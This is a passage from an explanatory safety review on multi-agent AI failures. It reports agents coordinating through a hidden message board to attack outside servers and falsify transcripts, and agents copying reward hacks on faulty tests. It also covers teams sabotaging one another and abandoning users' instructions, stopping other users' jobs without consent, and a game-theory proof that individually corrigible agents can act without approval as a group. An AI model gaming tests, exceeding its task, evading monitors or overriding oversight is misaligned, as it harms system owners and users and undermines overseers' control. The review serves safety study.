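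Credit assignment is another reason to take the inference seriously. An agent that asks for a missing file and receives it can complete its task, so training rewards the request, but the agent that supplies the file usually gains nothing. Rewarded cheating can therefore explain why agents asked for help, but not why so many gave it or took risks for the group. Multi-agent training could explain the helping and risk-taking, although a language model could also have learned to be helpful from human writing.

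The evidence about difficult tasks is stronger. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI concludes that its agents had no safe way to stop when a task was broken or impossible.

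The figure doesn't prove that failure itself made agents cheat, because an agent that can't solve its task has longer to explore and come across the board than one that solves it and finishes. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the more they reasoned. Giving agents a safe way to stop would help whether failure or the extra time led to the cheating, because they would stop searching sooner.

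### Did the group change its members?

The board may have led agents to misbehave, or it may have attracted agents that were already misbehaving. Anderson (2026) points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. METR's findings support this. The agents that found the board usually had impossible tasks and had started looking for a way to cheat, and they were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

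But the board did change how those agents later behaved. On July 11, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, after one of them showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. The July runs were tests, not training, so the agents' behavior changed because of what they read and not because new rewards had changed their policy.

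Peer pressure caused only part of that increase, since the discovery also made the attack look more useful. METR had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found that 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 wanted to help their peers. METR didn't check these labels closely, but they suggest that most agents had their own reasons to join and that the group gave them a method and a target.

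The clearest evidence of influence comes from agents that first objected and then went along. One reasoned that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it." There are only a few such quotations, and nobody knows what these agents would have done without the board. Finding out would require running the same model on the same tasks with and without the board, which outside researchers can't do because OpenAI has closed off access to the model. However, controlled experiments with other models, covered in the next section, show that agents can pick up cheating from one another.

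### What the investigators could not check

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could study, and the two organizations agreed on seven questions. Six closely matched questions METR had already published for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Training was outside the investigation's scope, so the investigators couldn't confirm OpenAI's account of the causes. They also couldn't query the research model. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

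METR estimates that its data covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts were far too long for people to read in full, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The analysis contained errors, and METR worried that it might present the agents too charitably or make their coordination look more impressive than it was. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The changes METR found were all obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. The main counts and dates are much more reliable than the descriptions of motives.

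OpenAI had access to the training data, but it was investigating itself. It also adjusted its monitors after learning what had gone wrong, which helps the monitors find similar behavior but may cause them to miss other kinds. The agents' written reasoning is informative because they often stated plainly that they were breaking rules, but it may leave out some of what influenced their decisions.

### The same behavior on other tasks

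In September, researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had been using public wikis as message boards too. The agents were working on a web research benchmark and exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). Citing Reuters, tbreak reports more than 15,000 edits on one German site. The first successful edit was on May 24, and activity rose sharply in June, when agents began to address one another and pool answers. Researchers soon found that the agents had reached at least 12 more websites, according to Nolan (2026, *OpenAI's AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). The behavior was therefore not specific to ExploitGym or hacking tasks.

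Anthropic's agents have reportedly also coordinated. Anderson cites a UK AI Security Institute report that copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. He thinks Anthropic probably trains its models to work with other agents in a similar way, but this is unconfirmed.

Two studies from November show that small details of the setup, as well as training, affect whether agents coordinate. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), two of four agents each held half of a computation, and nobody told them that they shared a storage space. One model's agents coordinated through it in 50 of 50 trials when given an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, but in only one of 50 without that instruction. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that a single configuration line listing a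 shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the agents in these studies did not build their own channel, but both results suggest that a test can miss coordination if its setup differs slightly from real use.

In a test it created after the incident, OpenAI found that running models with the instructions and software that customers use could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks more than 100-fold.

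### Changes to multi-agent training

OpenAI still trains its models to work together, but it is building training environments that teach them to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. Other environments teach them to stay within their original task even when they meet persuasive agents or find exposed credentials. OpenAI is also expanding rewards for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. AI monitors now read the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever those models use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. According to OpenAI, these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

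These changes address the causes that OpenAI identified, but its August reports give no results from the new training. Rewarding agents for stopping safely has the best support, because the board's activity centered so strongly on unsolved tasks. Teaching agents to distrust one another is riskier. Anderson warns that an agent trained to resist others may become too attached to its own goal, and cites an example from Anthropic. After training that included resisting hostile agents, Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to business-specific training. The behavior disappeared in a later model trained without either.

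## Language-model agents working in teams

Most reinforcement learning for language models rewards each model for its own answers. Developers can also train several models together on a shared task, and OpenAI suspects that this kind of training taught its agents to look for one another.

### One reward for the whole team

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called MAGRPO. Each agent receives its own prompt and writes a response, which counts as a single action. The responses together form the team's solution and earn one joint reward. The team attempts the same task $G$ times, and each attempt gets an advantage, which is its total reward $R^{(g)}$ minus the group's average:

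$$\hat A^{(g)}=R^{(g)}-\frac1G\sum_{k=1}^{G}R^{(k)}$$

Training makes every agent's response more likely if the attempt was above the group average and less likely if it was below. This average replaces the central critic that many team algorithms use, because critics don't scale well to the enormous number of possible responses.

In one test, two copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to write a short and a detailed summary of the same Reddit post. They scored 94.5% on the combined reward, compared with 23.2% for two models that worked in parallel without this training. The reward measured the summaries' lengths, shared vocabulary and use of transition words. The pair learned to coordinate on those measures, but the score is weak evidence that the summaries were better to read.

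All the agents receive the same advantage, so one of them can earn credit while contributing little. Suppose agent A writes a program, and agent B can either check it or do nothing. A working program earns a reward of 10, and a check adds 1.

| Attempt | A's program | B's action | Team reward | Advantage for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | works | nothing | 10 | 4.75 |
| 2 | works | nothing | 10 | 4.75 |
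| 3 | fails | checks | 1 | −4.25 |
| 4 | fails | nothing | 0 | −5.25 |

B's check raised the reward in attempt 3, but this update makes checking less likely because A happened to fail. Over many groups, A's luck averages out, and B should slowly learn to check. But if the reward doesn't depend on what a check would catch, such as a security flaw, B has no reason to learn to check for it. And if A earns its 10 by cheating and B notices, B gets full credit for staying silent.

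*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a 2025 survey, warns that joint training makes credit assignment harder because a reward may depend on a long chain of exchanges. Another survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), describes two remedies. One rescales each agent's advantages separately, which makes training more stable. The other uses Shapley values, which credit each agent with the average amount it adds to the team's reward, taken over every order in which the agents could join. Calculating these values exactly requires the reward for every possible subset of the team, or 1,024 subsets for ten agents.

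### Changed weights and changed context

MAGRPO changes a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so its effects carry over to every later conversation. A model with fixed weights can also change its behavior during a conversation, because each response depends on the messages, files and code it has read. If $\pi_\theta(a|h)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $a$ after history $h$, training changes $\theta$ and reading changes $h$. A new conversation clears the history, but the old material can affect the agent again if it reads that material in its notes or in shared files.

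A teammate can't easily tell these two kinds of change apart, but they need different remedies. Developers can address the first by changing the training, and the second by controlling what agents read.

### How cheating spreads through a team

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, all with fixed weights. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Agents were instructed not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Cheating agents made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer it expected.

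When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check labeled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. That gap may overstate the influence of teammates, since some problems probably made cheating more likely across the whole team.

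A more controlled experiment planted either one accepted cheat in the record or none. With the cheat present, 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, compared with 44% without it. The rates were 86% and 9% for GPT-4.1, and 58% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

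Luna's high starting cheating rate of 44% probably came from telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among single agents who were told this and saw no one else's work, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when they were not told this.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, but even a rejected one shows them how to pass a test that honest code can't pass.

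Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. When the record had no labels, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. In a direct comparison, 82% of warned agents cheated when the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record, compared with 20% when it was unlabeled. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but nobody has tested this.

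To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no code carried a label. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the overall cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings. On the second problem, no agent copied the planted cheat, so one cheater doesn't always cause cheating to spread.

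The habit also carried over to new problems within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This is consistent with the change being mostly in the context. It could become lasting if developers later trained a model on such conversations.

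### Safety checks that nobody makes

Agents can also make a team less safe without copying anything. In April 2026, Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that teams of models sometimes behaved worse than one copy of the same model (*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*). Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing a single coding agent with a team of one manager and eight coders (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026).

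One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients, catching 95% would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to favor one goal over the other.

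Teams favored cost much more than single agents did. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of Claude Mythos Preview than for single agents, or 16 to 17 more missed cases out of 28. It was 36 points lower for Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 to 5 points lower for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from the model's general ability or its results on a different team task.

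Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each group member leaves a problem to the others. Coders concentrated on their own modules, so teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice missed cases or try to fix them. The table shows each arrangement's average improvement over the basic team across the models, and how much of that improvement those three behaviors statistically explain.

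| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught (points) | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the finished program and could change any file. The manager wrote the document before dividing up the work, and it seems to have made each coder more cautious without getting anyone to test the whole program. Using the safety lead and the document together was the most reliable fix on both tasks, though on the news task it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. The group chat's gain was not statistically significant. Having agents review one another's work was unreliable, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

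The evidence that a lead helps is stronger than the evidence for why it helps. The researchers assigned the lead, but didn't assign which teams tested or repaired their programs. They also used an AI model to label these behaviors and gave it each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. On the news task, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the agents were Claude models.

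### One agent for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people but share a resource. It compared a team with one agent per user to a single coordinator agent that served everyone. The study tested five models in 77 scenarios across four settings.

In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Teams that couldn't communicate achieved 7%. Many agents in larger teams did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25%.

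GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with these interventions usually scored higher than others in the same scenario, so total value is a poor measure of whether the agents treated each user acceptably.

Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight scored higher than the coordinator. In a similar setting, agents had to get code fixes approved before a deadline. Claude teams reached 97% of the best possible value there once they had a priority order and the lead had told them which fix to drop. The coordinators reached 92% and 93%.

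In a fully booked clinic, each agent had to get an urgent patient an appointment and rebook anyone who lost a place. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70% of cases and the coordinator in 85%. In 80% of the cases the team missed, at least one agent eventually had every fact about the patient's urgency, so missing information wasn't the main reason for the failures. Clear instructions to insist on a same-day visit, use information from other callers and book before ending the call raised the team's success across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. Opus 5 teams also did better without direct messages between agents (81.0% against 69.5%).

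Anthropic found a related weakness in groups of four agents choosing between two options. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, while only individual members knew the decisive facts. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

In the last setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a special request. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the team did. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request but often had not read it yet. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes with a check that blocked orders while messages were unread, 73% succeeded. When they reran the episodes with no change, 46% succeeded, so the check accounts for only part of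 the recovery. Allowing only a lead to place the order fixed 47%, which is no real improvement over rerunning with no change.

### Conflicting assignments

Agents may also have conflicting instructions. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

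Agents of every model tested came to assume that the others were deliberately obstructing them, and sabotaged the others' work. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as someone else's. Outcomes differed widely by model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes. Most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 episodes either ended with one agent locking out the others or remained unsettled. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly settled within two hours.

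Agents sometimes did serious damage before reaching a truce. In some Mythos episodes, one agent locked out the others, then restored their access and negotiated. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a speed contest between the languages, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. This ended the conflict, but nobody had authorized the agents to settle it that way.

### When copies make the same choice

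Similar agents also interfere with each other without any hostility. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, many wrote programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Repeating a request makes sense for one agent, but it overloads the system when every agent does it.

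In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared project the same name. Agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma all chose to betray at the same time. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both lose if both do it. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different developers.

A traffic simulation shows how harmful this similarity can be. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, warned 50 GPT agents that others might follow the same routing tip. The agents crowded onto one road, and their average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on that road could have saved 69 minutes by switching roads alone, so this wasn't a Nash equilibrium. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction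 but didn't all end up on one road.

### Agents that wait alone but act together

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that agents that are each corrigible alone can fail to be corrigible as a group. In their model, an agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The person knows the action's true value $u$ but makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability $e^{u/\beta}/(e^{u/\beta}+1)$, where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes.

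The agent is uncertain about $u$. If its belief is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it prefers to wait when

$$|\mu|\le\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

With $\sigma=\beta=1$, it waits if it expects a value between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, it is confident enough to decide for itself.

Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, so each would wait if it were alone. If both campaigns run, they share a budget and are worth $0.4u_1+0.6u_2$. The table gives the agents' expected payoffs, with agent 1's first.

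| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both wait, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Agent 2 can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by acting too. The only equilibrium without randomizing is for both to act. Waiting is risky for each agent because the person might approve only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

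When agent 2 acts, agent 1's decision depends on what its own campaign would add, $z=0.4u_1+0.6u_2-u_2$. Agent 1 expects $z$ to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32, so the limit for waiting is 0.16 and it acts. If the campaigns' combined value were instead $u_1+u_2$, $z$ would equal $u_1$ and agent 1 would wait, as it does alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility carries over to the group in this additive case, for any number of agents.

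The failure requires agents that can override the off switch and that expect the person to make mistakes. If they believed the person always chose the best option, waiting would never be worse than acting. The model also assumes that the agents decide simultaneously, can't communicate and know each other's beliefs. The result proves that the problem can occur, but no one has yet measured how often language models reason this way.

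An earlier version of the paper gives an example of two countries' cyber-defense systems. Each gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act, but a system that waits while the other acts gets only 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that each system may act simply because it expects the other to.

### What a formal guarantee would need

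Cost limits, shields and barrier functions all depend on information that designers of language-model teams usually lack. A shield needs a model of every state that could follow each joint action. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can write $10^{500}$ different 100-token responses, and the effect of each response also depends on how the other agents interpret it. Nobody could list these possibilities in advance, and the agents fighting over a program kept finding new forms of sabotage.

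A guarantee on expected cost requires a cost that can be measured. Missed sepsis cases are easy to count when the correct diagnoses are known, but dishonesty is harder to measure. In Vaid's experiments, the automatic check accepted code that cheated and rejected honest code, so limiting failed tests would have encouraged cheating. Paliskara and colleagues used a language model to count false claims about people, but didn't compare its judgments with human ones. A limit on a cost measured this way restricts only what the model detects.

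The guarantees also assume that designers know which agents are involved. MACPO adds up policy changes over a fixed team, and a shield contract needs a promise from every agent. The theorem behind GCBF+ allows any number of robots, but all of them must follow the rule. OpenAI's tests were supposed to have one agent each, but about 1,200 agents ended up exchanging messages.

Designers can still guarantee narrower properties by controlling the tools that agents use. The check on unread messages works like a small shield, because the ordering system can detect unread messages and block the order without any model of what the agents might write. The check ensures that the agent has received the messages before it orders, but not that it follows them, and 27% of the rerun Opus 5 episodes still failed.

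A job queue could similarly accept at most one request per second from each account. Ten agents with one account each could then have at most 36,000 requests accepted an hour, whatever they wrote. They could exceed that total if they were able to open new accounts.
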